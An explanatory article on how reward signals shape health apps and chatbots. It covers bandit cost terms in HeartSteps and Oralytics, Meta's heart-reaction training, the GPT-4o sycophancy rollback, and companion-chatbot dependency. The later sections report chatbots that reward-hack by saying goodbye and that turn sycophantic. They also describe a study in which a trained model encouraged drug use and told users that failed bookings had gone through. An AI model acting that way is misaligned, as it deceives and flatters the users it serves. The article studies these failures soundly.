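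Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study more than a gradual build-up of wanting.

By the end, people who had used a warm chatbot also said they were 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3 to 8). They had come to see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and were somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious.

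These are all self-reports, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who complete four weeks of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single session, even though both groups came from the same pool. The researchers did randomize warmth within the four-week trial, but they found no significant difference in goodbyes between the warm and cold versions overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. The behavioural evidence that warmth increases wanting is therefore weaker than the questionnaire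 evidence.

### How many people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (separation distress), then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

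Over time, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. For most participants, wanting and liking rose or fell together.

The 23% of participants whose liking fell while their wanting rose is somewhat less than chance would produce. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two trends were independent, about 28% would show both ($0.41 \times 0.68$). The sorting also ignores the size of a change, so someone whose ratings barely moved counts the same as someone who grew bored with the chatbot and still dreaded losing it.

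The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. The combination was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones (p = .025, one-sided), or one more case for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared warm chatbots discussing emotional topics with cold chatbots discussing political topics. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but the harm here is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis of dependency.

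The topic of conversation mattered as well as the tone. At first, people who discussed personal and emotional matters found the chatbot more engaging than those who discussed politics, but the difference disappeared over the month. They rated it 4 points less helpful on average, yet relied on it more, and the gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

### A month of conversations and wellbeing

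Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing with two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health, which combined the WHO-5, the PHQ-4, eight loneliness questions and a short questionnaire about contact with family and friends. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not measurably differ on either score. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm from warmth over the month unlikely, though warmth could still have had large effects in subgroups, such as very lonely people. Mood straight after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the warm chatbots, but this benefit shrank over the month.

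People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers compared both groups with people in the single-session study to find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. The emotional group scored about the same as the single-session group, while the political group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher. This would suggest that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did direct harm, but the groups being compared were again not randomized. The published interval for the 0.09 estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is also so asymmetric that it may be a misprint.

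In good friendships and marriages, the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens, and people are usually better off for it, so growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues argue that this trial shows a different pattern, because participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, especially by the warmer versions, and their social health didn't improve. Attachment grew within the trial's four weeks, but the benefits of a relationship may take longer to appear.

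The researchers also paid participants for their time, with bonuses for completing each week, so the trial can't show who would have kept coming back unpaid. Outside a trial, a company can count return visits, but the count includes both people who enjoy the chatbot and people who no longer enjoy it much but find it hard to stop.

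## Building a reward that counts delayed costs

A message that adds steps today can still be a mistake if it weakens the response to later messages. A learning system therefore has to compare a message's immediate gain with its effect on everything that follows. The *Bellman equation* is the standard way to make this comparison.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the system can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it makes the best choice at every decision point. That total is the immediate reward of the best option plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

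$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ E[R_t \mid s, a] + \gamma\, E[V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid s, a] \Big\}$$

For an app that either sends a message ($a = 1$) or stays silent ($a = 0$), sending is the better choice only if

$$\underbrace{E[R_t \mid s, 1] - E[R_t \mid s, 0]}_{\text{immediate gain}} \;>\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\big(E[V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid s, 0] - E[V^*(S_{t+1}) \mid s, 1]\big)}_{\text{loss in future value}}$$

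In the earlier example of two walking suggestions in one day, the lunchtime message immediately adds 100 steps but reduces future value by $150\gamma$.

The loss can also be negative. A message that helps build a habit brings later benefits, so the app should send it even if it does nothing today.

A contextual bandit sets the loss to zero, so it favours sending whenever the immediate gain is positive.

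### Why designers still use bandits

Estimating the loss in future value takes a lot of data. In *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they did not attempt this for Oralytics, an app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth. Each person would contribute only 140 decision points, and brushing varies greatly between sessions. The team also needed software that would finish its updates on time every day, because changing the algorithm during a clinical trial would risk the trial's validity.

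Experimenting on people to collect more data can also burden them or lead them to stop using the system, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*.

The discount factor allows for choices between a bandit and a learner that counts all later rewards equally. Gazi and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each decision point. On average it then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ decision points, which is its *effective horizon*. A longer horizon takes in more of a message's consequences, but also more noise. If every reward has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the discounted total has variance

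$$\sigma^2(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (decision points) | Weight on a reward five decision points later | Noise variance, relative to a bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bandit) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 | 50 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that added up the rewards it observed would need about five times as much data as a bandit to estimate its target equally precisely. Modelling how one situation leads to the next can reduce the noise, but errors in that model then distort the estimates.

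Lengthening the horizon therefore removes a bias towards the present but adds variance, a trade-off that *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) also discusses. When data are scarce, the added variance can do more harm than the bias did, so a bandit may achieve more long-run reward than a method designed to maximize it.

### Charging a bandit for each message

Designers can also keep the bandit and subtract an estimate of the future loss from its reward. The walking suggestion from the previous section loses its effect with use and recovers with rest. A bandit sends it every day, and in the long run the user takes about 20 extra steps a day. If the designers deduct 50 steps from the reward for every message, the bandit soon starts sending it every other day, because a message on the day after another would add only about 47 steps, less than the deduction. The user then averages about 37 extra steps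 a day instead of 20.

With a deduction of 80 steps, the bandit sends a message every third day and the user takes about 30 extra steps a day, but with a deduction of 100 it never sends anything. A fixed deduction is also the same for every message, though one more message probably does more harm when the user has already had a lot of them.

*Personalized HeartSteps* presents an algorithm for a later version of the walking app in which the cost depends on recent messages. The software keeps a running count, the *dosage*:

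$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app sent a message} \\ 0 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

With five decision points a day, a message's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The dosage would approach 20 if the app sent a message at every decision point, and 12 if it sent three a day.

The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate the loss in future value, and favours a suggestion only when its estimated immediate effect exceeds that loss. This is the Bellman comparison with a rough estimate in place of the true loss in future value. Estimating how future value depends on dosage alone takes far less data than modelling how messages affect a person's location, mood, activity and the rest of their situation.

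The protocol for the HeartSteps II study, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describes how the sending probabilities adapt. Every night, the software reviews how each participant has responded to earlier suggestions. If someone's response has weakened, for instance through habituation, it sends fewer suggestions to give them a break. A dosage term can hold messages back before the response weakens, provided its estimate of how much they weaken later responses is about right.

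As Trella and colleagues note, the HeartSteps cost term depends only on what the app has sent, not on how the user has been doing. But someone who already walks a lot may find another suggestion more annoying than someone who doesn't.

### Oralytics: a cost above set thresholds

Oralytics includes the user's recent behaviour in the reward's penalty term. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the app decides twice a day, an hour before their usual brushing times, whether to send a prompt. The proximal outcome is brushing quality $Q_t$, the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds with too much pressure. Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes, and the team capped $Q_t$ at 180 seconds so that the algorithm would not learn to encourage over-brushing.

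The reward is $R_t = Q_t - C_t$. The cost $C_t$ is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost is

$$C_t = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B_t > 111]\;\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > 0.5] \;+\; \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > 0.8].$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $\bar B_t$ is the person's average brushing quality over the last 14 decision points, and $\bar A_t$ is the share of those decision points at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decision points, with the latest counting for 11% and the one a week ago for 4%. After a week without prompts, six prompts in a row are enough to raise $\bar A_t$ above 0.5, and ten raise it above 0.8.

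The penalty $\xi_1$ applies to people who already brush well and have had prompts more than about half the time. The team expected good brushers to get annoyed sooner, and set the cut-off of 111 at the median brushing time in an earlier study. The penalty $\xi_2$ applies to anyone who has had prompts more than about 80% of the time. With both penalties at 100, the values the team planned to use, one more prompt costs the following:

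| Recent brushing quality | Recent share of prompts | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 90 | 0.85 | 100 |
| 120 | 0.85 | 200 |

Suppose a user with a recent average of 120 and a prompt share of 0.6 would brush for 130 good seconds tonight with a prompt and 120 without. After a penalty of 100, the reward with the prompt is $130 - 100 = 30$, compared with 120 without it, so the algorithm learns not to send the prompt. Someone with a recent average of 90 has no penalty, so the same ten-second gain would justify a prompt.

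Because the cost can never be negative, the reward cannot credit prompts for building a habit. If early prompts improve later brushing more than that night's brushing, this reward undervalues them.

### How the team chose the penalties

Trella and colleagues chose the penalties by simulation. They had brushing records from 13 people, none of whom had received prompts, so they had to assume how much a prompt would help. Simulated users became less responsive after too many prompts and recovered if they were no longer getting too many a week later. In the mildest version, a user's responsiveness fell to 80% of its original level, and in the harshest it fell to zero.

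The team tested combinations of penalties between 0 and 180, running 100 simulated trials of 72 users for each. In every version, the bandit without penalties did worst. In the harshest version, average brushing quality ranged from about 84 to 96 seconds, depending on the penalties.

The best penalties depended on how strongly users habituated. When habituation was mild, the best value of $\xi_1$ was zero, because extra prompts to good brushers did more good than harm. Higher penalties worked better when habituation was severe. Setting both penalties to 100 was a compromise between these cases, and between results for the average user and for the users who brushed worst.

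The simulations favoured the cost term because simulated users became less responsive under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalties, with the same averages and thresholds. The results show that a penalty helps if the designers have guessed correctly when people tire of prompts. Testing that guess requires data from real users.

### What the deployed trial found

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, and 72 of them had usable data. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same cost formula for the trial's algorithm. It also describes how the software drew prompts at random from a large stock, so people rarely saw the same one twice.

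In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether chance could explain what the algorithm appeared to have learned. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with no advantage to sending a prompt in that situation, then compared the algorithm's estimates in these simulations with its estimates in the real trial.

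In some situations the real estimates clearly differed. The algorithm had learned to favour evening prompts for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had learned to avoid morning prompts for people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. But an apparent benefit of morning prompts for some poor brushers could easily have been due to chance.

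These estimates describe the reward, which includes the penalties, and not brushing quality alone. Neither penalty applies at 100 seconds and 45%, but the algorithm models the benefit of a prompt as a straight-line function of recent brushing and recent prompts. Because a straight line can't jump at a threshold, penalties above the thresholds also lower the estimates just below them. Some of what the algorithm learned about good brushers may therefore reflect the designers' penalties.

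The trial supports the team's concern about stability. The server that ran the algorithm failed for two days in November and two days in January, affecting 23 and then 24 participants. Every day, the software had prepared a schedule of prompts for the whole study period, so the app could fall back on the last one it had received.

The algorithm learned a single rule from everyone's data to reduce noise. In a simulation built from the trial's data, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the single rule and 69.4 seconds with a separate rule for each participant. Pooling ignores differences between people, but the software could learn little about those differences from 140 decision points per person.

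The paper leaves the trial's health results to a separate analysis. Because the same algorithm chose everyone's prompts, the trial can't show whether an ordinary bandit would have done worse.

Controlled trials of exercise apps have compared learning algorithms with other ways of choosing messages. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on PEARL, a large randomized trial of messages personalized by a learning algorithm. The algorithm significantly increased walking in the short term, but the difference at two months, the primary outcome, was not statistically significant. A version with fixed rules had no significant advantage at all.

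### ADAPT: twelve decisions and one weekly score

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned ADAPT trial, which replaces the bandit with a learning algorithm that looks several weeks ahead. The trial will include 150 people in cardiac rehabilitation, and about half of them will get activity suggestions from the algorithm for 36 weeks. The team scheduled the trial to begin in autumn 2026, and the results in the paper come from simulations.

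The reward is a weekly questionnaire score, from 1 to 7, for how people feel about being physically active. The team chose it because people who enjoy exercise tend to do more of it later. The score is therefore a proxy for lasting activity, but it is probably closer to the trial's aim than a half-hour step count.

The app can send a suggestion twice a day from Monday to Saturday, so each weekly score covers 12 decisions. If the score rises from 4.5 to 4.8, you can't tell from the score alone which suggestions helped. Machine learning researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

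To make it more tractable, the team drew a diagram of how they think suggestions affect the score. It contains two main pathways:

- **Benefit:** a suggestion leads to more steps in the next four hours and makes people expect exercise to feel better, which raises the score at the end of the week.
- **Burden:** too many or badly timed suggestions make people use the app and wristband less and see the app as less useful. In the following week they walk less and look forward to exercise less, which lowers the score at the end of that week.

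A suggestion's burden affects the score a week later than its benefit does, so a learner that counted only the next score would include the benefit and miss much of the burden.

Liu and colleagues considered two ways to give the algorithm earlier information. *Potential-based reward shaping* adds a term for changes in how useful people find the app. With $b_w$ for the estimated questionnaire score in week $w$ and $e_w$ for the estimated usefulness, the reward becomes

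$$R_{w+1} = b_{w+1} + \gamma e_{w+1} - e_w.$$

If usefulness falls from 2 to 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the extra term is $0.9 \times 1.5 - 2 = -0.65$. The algorithm gets this signal without waiting another week for the questionnaire score to fall.

Shaping doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, because the extra terms cancel when the algorithm adds up discounted rewards. Over $W$ weeks, they sum to

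$$\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} \gamma^w(\gamma e_{w+1} - e_w) = \gamma^W e_W - e_0.$$

The starting value $e_0$ is the same whatever the app does, and after 36 weeks with $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor $\gamma^W$ is only about 0.02. The Oralytics penalties, by contrast, are meant to change which action the bandit ranks highest, and if they are wrong, it will keep ranking the wrong action highest.

*Reward redistribution* divides each weekly reward among the 12 decisions. The software fits a model that predicts the weekly reward as a sum of 12 parts, one for each decision. Each part depends on the situation at that decision point and on what happened afterwards, such as how much the person walked or used the app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weekly reward is 4.8, so each decision would get 0.4 with no other information. If past scores were higher in weeks when people walked more after suggestions,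 a suggestion that led to a walk might get 0.6 and an ignored one 0.3. The model uses only the extra walking it attributes to the suggestion, since people also walk without one.

Redistribution restores some of the dependence on immediate responses that the weekly score was supposed to remove. The model learns the value of a walk from the weekly scores, but with few scores per person it can easily credit the wrong thing.

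### How the ADAPT learners did in simulation

The simulations used data from an earlier 12-week micro-randomized trial. Of the 43 people who completed it, Liu and colleagues excluded eight for missing data and seven whose scores were already too high to improve much. Each of the 200 simulated trials drew 75 participants from models of the remaining 28 and followed them for 36 weeks.

The team built three versions of the simulator, with weak, moderate and strong effects. They measured strength by how much a very good policy, trained on thousands of simulated histories, raised the total score compared with never sending anything. The gains were 0.28, 0.48 and 0.81 times the standard deviation of the random variation in one person's total.

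A weekly discount factor of 0.9 did better than 0.5 in all three versions. The trial's objective counts all 36 weeks equally, but a factor of 0.5 gives a score three weeks ahead a weight of only 0.125, compared with 0.73 under a factor of 0.9.

Yet the standard learner with a discount factor of 0.9 did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Its sending probabilities barely changed during the simulated trials. The learner with a discount factor of 0.5 came to send fewer suggestions in the afternoon without sending more in the morning. So the longer horizon seems to have done better mainly because it kept the learner from picking up a bad policy.

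This is the bias-variance trade-off. The longer horizon matched the trial's goal better, but at most 36 noisy scores per person were too few to tell which suggestions served it.

Shaping alone did not help either. Only shaping combined with redistribution beat random sending, by moving suggestions towards the morning. The gain was small when effects were weak or moderate and clear when they were strong. The team created the strong effects by amplifying the pathway through steps in the next four hours, one of the signals that redistribution relies on. The method therefore did best in conditions that were unusually favourable to it.

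Liu and colleagues chose this combination for the trial, with a discount factor of 0.9. The simulations did not include a bandit with a cost term like the one in Oralytics, so they don't show whether the more complicated design is worth using.

The estimate of usefulness could also be wrong. The team planned to base it partly on weekly ratings of the app, but the ratings got a weight of zero when they fitted the formula to the earlier trial. The estimate now depends on daily survey completion, app page views and wristband wear. If someone learns to exercise without the app and stops opening it, the formula would count this as a decline in usefulness. Many women in the Mindsurf trial stopped opening their app while their mental health stayed better. Because the shaping terms cancel over time, an error in the estimate shouldn't change the algorithm's goal, but it could slow learning or lead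 to poor choices along the way.

### Rewarding what the phone can measure

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial that aims to reduce how much salt people with high blood pressure eat, and its reward is use of the app. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe how the team chose this reward in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. When the phone's GPS detects that a participant has arrived at a restaurant or grocery store, the app can send a notification. Participants can open the app to look up low-salt dishes and products.

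The team had no quick way to measure whether people then chose food with less salt. No phone sensor records it. Frequent questionnaires would have burdened people, many would have gone unanswered, and the answers might have been inaccurate. Laboratory tests could not measure a single meal soon after a notification. The team therefore rewarded the algorithm whenever the person opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving.

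Gonzalez and colleagues expect this proxy to work well in the first few months, when people don't yet have a routine for choosing low-salt food and need the app to do it. It should work less well towards the end, when participants who know which products to buy may no longer open the app. The algorithm would then learn that notifications aren't working and might send fewer than the team would like, since even people with a good routine might benefit from a reminder. The team accepted this risk because fewer notifications also mean less habituation and burden. They plan to check after the trial whether the proxy was suitable.

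The proxy can also fail early on. If someone opens the app, glances at it and orders the salty dish anyway, the algorithm gets the same reward as if they had changed their order. It could learn to favour sending notifications when people are curious or bored over sending them when people are ready to choose differently.

A longer horizon would make the proxy worse. Suppose one notification teaches a person to check labels, so they open the app ten fewer times over the following months. The Bellman comparison counts those missed openings as a loss in future value. A far-sighted learner with this reward would therefore tend to avoid the notification that helped most, while a bandit, which ignores later openings, would still send it.

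## How user reactions become a training signal for chatbots

Chatbot developers have much the same problem as the LowSalt4Life 2 team, which had no quick way to find out what people ate. Developers rarely learn whether a user who complained about a friend later apologised, or whether the friendship recovered. But they can ask people which of two replies is better, and count thumbs-ups, emoji and return visits.

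### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further so that it answers the way they want. In the classic form of RLHF, raters read a prompt $x$ and two possible replies, and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each reply $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores should predict which reply people pick. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games:

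$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)\,-\,r(x,y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If three quarters of raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel to one that asks how the friend saw it, the agreeing reply scores higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

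$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen reply beats rejected reply}).$$

The fitted model can also score replies that nobody has rated, so developers can use it to train the chatbot on millions of new ones. A common training objective is to maximise

$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's policy, $\pi_0$ is its policy before this stage of training, and KL measures how much the two differ. The penalty, whose strength is $\beta$, keeps the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well.

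This stage can exaggerate the raters' preferences. At the optimum, the odds of one reply over another are the original odds multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to agree or to ask a question before training, and agreeing scores 1.1 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, it will agree 75% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred agreement. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds become $3^5$, or 243 to 1, so it will agree more than 99% of the time.

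The scores also reflect how many people prefer a reply, but not how much depends on it. A friendlier greeting that 90% of raters slightly prefer gains 2.2 points, while a warning that could save a friendship gains only 0.2 if 55% prefer it.

### A judgment before any consequence

The reward for a reply is its score, which doesn't account for how the reply affects the user's next message or the friendship a month later. This version of RLHF resembles a contextual bandit with an immediate reward more than full reinforcement learning. Some newer methods count rewards over several turns of a conversation, but not after the user closes the chat.

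A chatbot's reward also comes earlier than the reward in most health apps. A HeartSteps step count records whether the person walked. A rater who compares two chatbot replies about a quarrel judges them before the user has acted on either, and the rater usually isn't the person who had the quarrel.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied whether people revise their ratings after acting on a reply. Their browser extension prompted eight people to rate chatbot conversations on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness, and prompted them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks it captured 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. Trust ratings changed (p = .045), mostly downwards, which participants attributed to checking other sources or reconsidering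 their options. With eight participants and six qualities, a p-value just under .05 is weak evidence, but the design is an easy way to find out which kinds of reply look worse later.

### Raters, thumbs, hearts and return visits

Developers have several signals to choose from, and these differ in what they can detect.

| Signal | Source and timing | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
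| Paid comparison | A rater, before anyone acts on the reply | Which reply follows instructions better, and errors the rater can spot | Errors the rater can't spot, and what happens to the user |
| Thumbs up or down | The user, during or just after the chat | Obvious failures, and whether the user was pleased | Harm the user hasn't noticed, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Emoji reaction | The user, on a small share of messages | Warmth and a pleasant ending | Most of what makes an answer correct or useful |
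| Retention | The user's visits, days or weeks later | Whether people come back | Which reply brought them back, and whether coming back is good for them |

Paid raters can follow written guidelines and compare two replies to the same prompt. A user normally sees only one reply, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether another would have been better. But users know what they wanted, which a rater has to guess.

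*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs predicted retention among users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users counted as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day replies that a user marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same increase in share, the odds were 5% higher with thumbs-ups and 7% lower with thumbs-downs. These differences are modest. If half of all users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means that about 52% would.

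The analysis adjusted for first-day chatbot use and other factors, but people who give hearts may still be more enthusiastic to begin with. It therefore can't show that replies designed to earn hearts will bring people back. Retention is also an ambiguous goal, since most of the benefit in the Mindsurf trial lasted even though use fell. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less.

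### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's researchers chose the heart, which they call a "Love Reaction", as their training signal. Users leave one by pressing and holding a message, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a single reply would receive a heart, rather than compare two replies. Hearts were overrepresented in the million training examples, at 10%.

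Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from real users. Han and colleagues then used the score as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety scores based on judgments by expert raters. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on the predicted heart score to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

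| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a test on real users, with about a million prompts for each version. A 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and the reward provides no information about the replies that got none. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated it as if every prompt were independent, although they randomized users, and some users probably give many more hearts than others. A correct interval is therefore likely to be wider and may include zero. The 28% increase is more certain because it is larger.

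The farewells are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward in a way the designers didn't want. In the training data, people often left a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts were also about half as likely as the original to end a reply with a question, such as how the friend saw the quarrel.

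Training on heart reactions taught the chatbot to end conversations, because many of the messages that had received hearts were goodbyes. Critics of user feedback often expect the opposite, a chatbot that keeps people talking. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow goodbyes when they are appropriate and discourage them otherwise.

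That wouldn't help with errors the helpfulness model also misses. The heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that the visible change was mostly in tone, with more cheerful replies and more exclamation marks. They don't report whether retention changed in the test, so it is unknown whether the extra hearts were related to people coming back.

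### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the problem, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

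The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable replies.

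An invented example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply one point more than an agreeable one, while the thumbs reward gives the agreeable reply two points more. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$, the candid reply's total reward exceeds the agreeable reply's by $1 - 2w$. This difference is 0.2 points at $w = 0.4$ and −0.2 at $w = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a chatbot that initially gave both replies equally often, raising $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share of candid replies from 73% to 27%.

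OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed the thumbs reward while keeping the other changes. The episode is good evidence that a major chatbot became more sycophantic after its developer added user reactions to training, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed.

The review before launch also relied heavily on immediate reactions. Small A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the positive user signals. A test that counts thumbs-ups can't show whether a model has learned to earn them through sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much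 on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

### What people like and what they learn from

The experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) suggests why thumbs ratings can push in this direction. Lee (2026) describes the design in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a romantic relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

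People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers, and explained their thinking in more depth. The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and engagement with the problem.

Lee's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The experiment also covered only one conversation and didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Feeling that you have learned something is an immediate reaction too, so the problem with a thumbs-up is partly what users are asked, as well as when. If the company asked users right after the chat what they had learned, the challenging chatbot would score higher. But training on those answers might teach a chatbot merely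 to sound instructive.

Ordinary use provides similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", or ways a conversation could leave people less in charge of their lives. The conversation could give someone false beliefs, the user could hand a moral judgment to the chatbot, or the user could let it make a decision or write a message that ought to express the user's own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

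In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was similar across topics. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had sent a message written by the chatbot that didn't reflect their values.

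Some of these users had come back to the same conversation to report what happened, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so their ratings could reflect the consequences. The comparison is partly circular, because the classifiers often identified this kind of harm by the user's regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Most people who adopted a false belief kept believing it, and waiting longer for a rating helps only if the user finds out that something went wrong.

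The ratings also don't show that disempowering replies caused the approval. Only some people rate conversations, and those who ask for a ready-made message may be easier to please than those who ask for help with a difficult program. To test whether the replies caused the approval, researchers would have to randomly assign disempowering or other replies to the same kind of request and compare the ratings.

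### Learning which users to mislead

Average ratings can also hide what happens to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In each round, a chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

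The experiments used four settings. In one, the user wanted a chatbot therapist to support a harmful habit, such as drug use. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The other two covered advice on risky choices and questions about politics. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and behaved well in most cases. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use when that pleased the user and told people that failed bookings had gone through.

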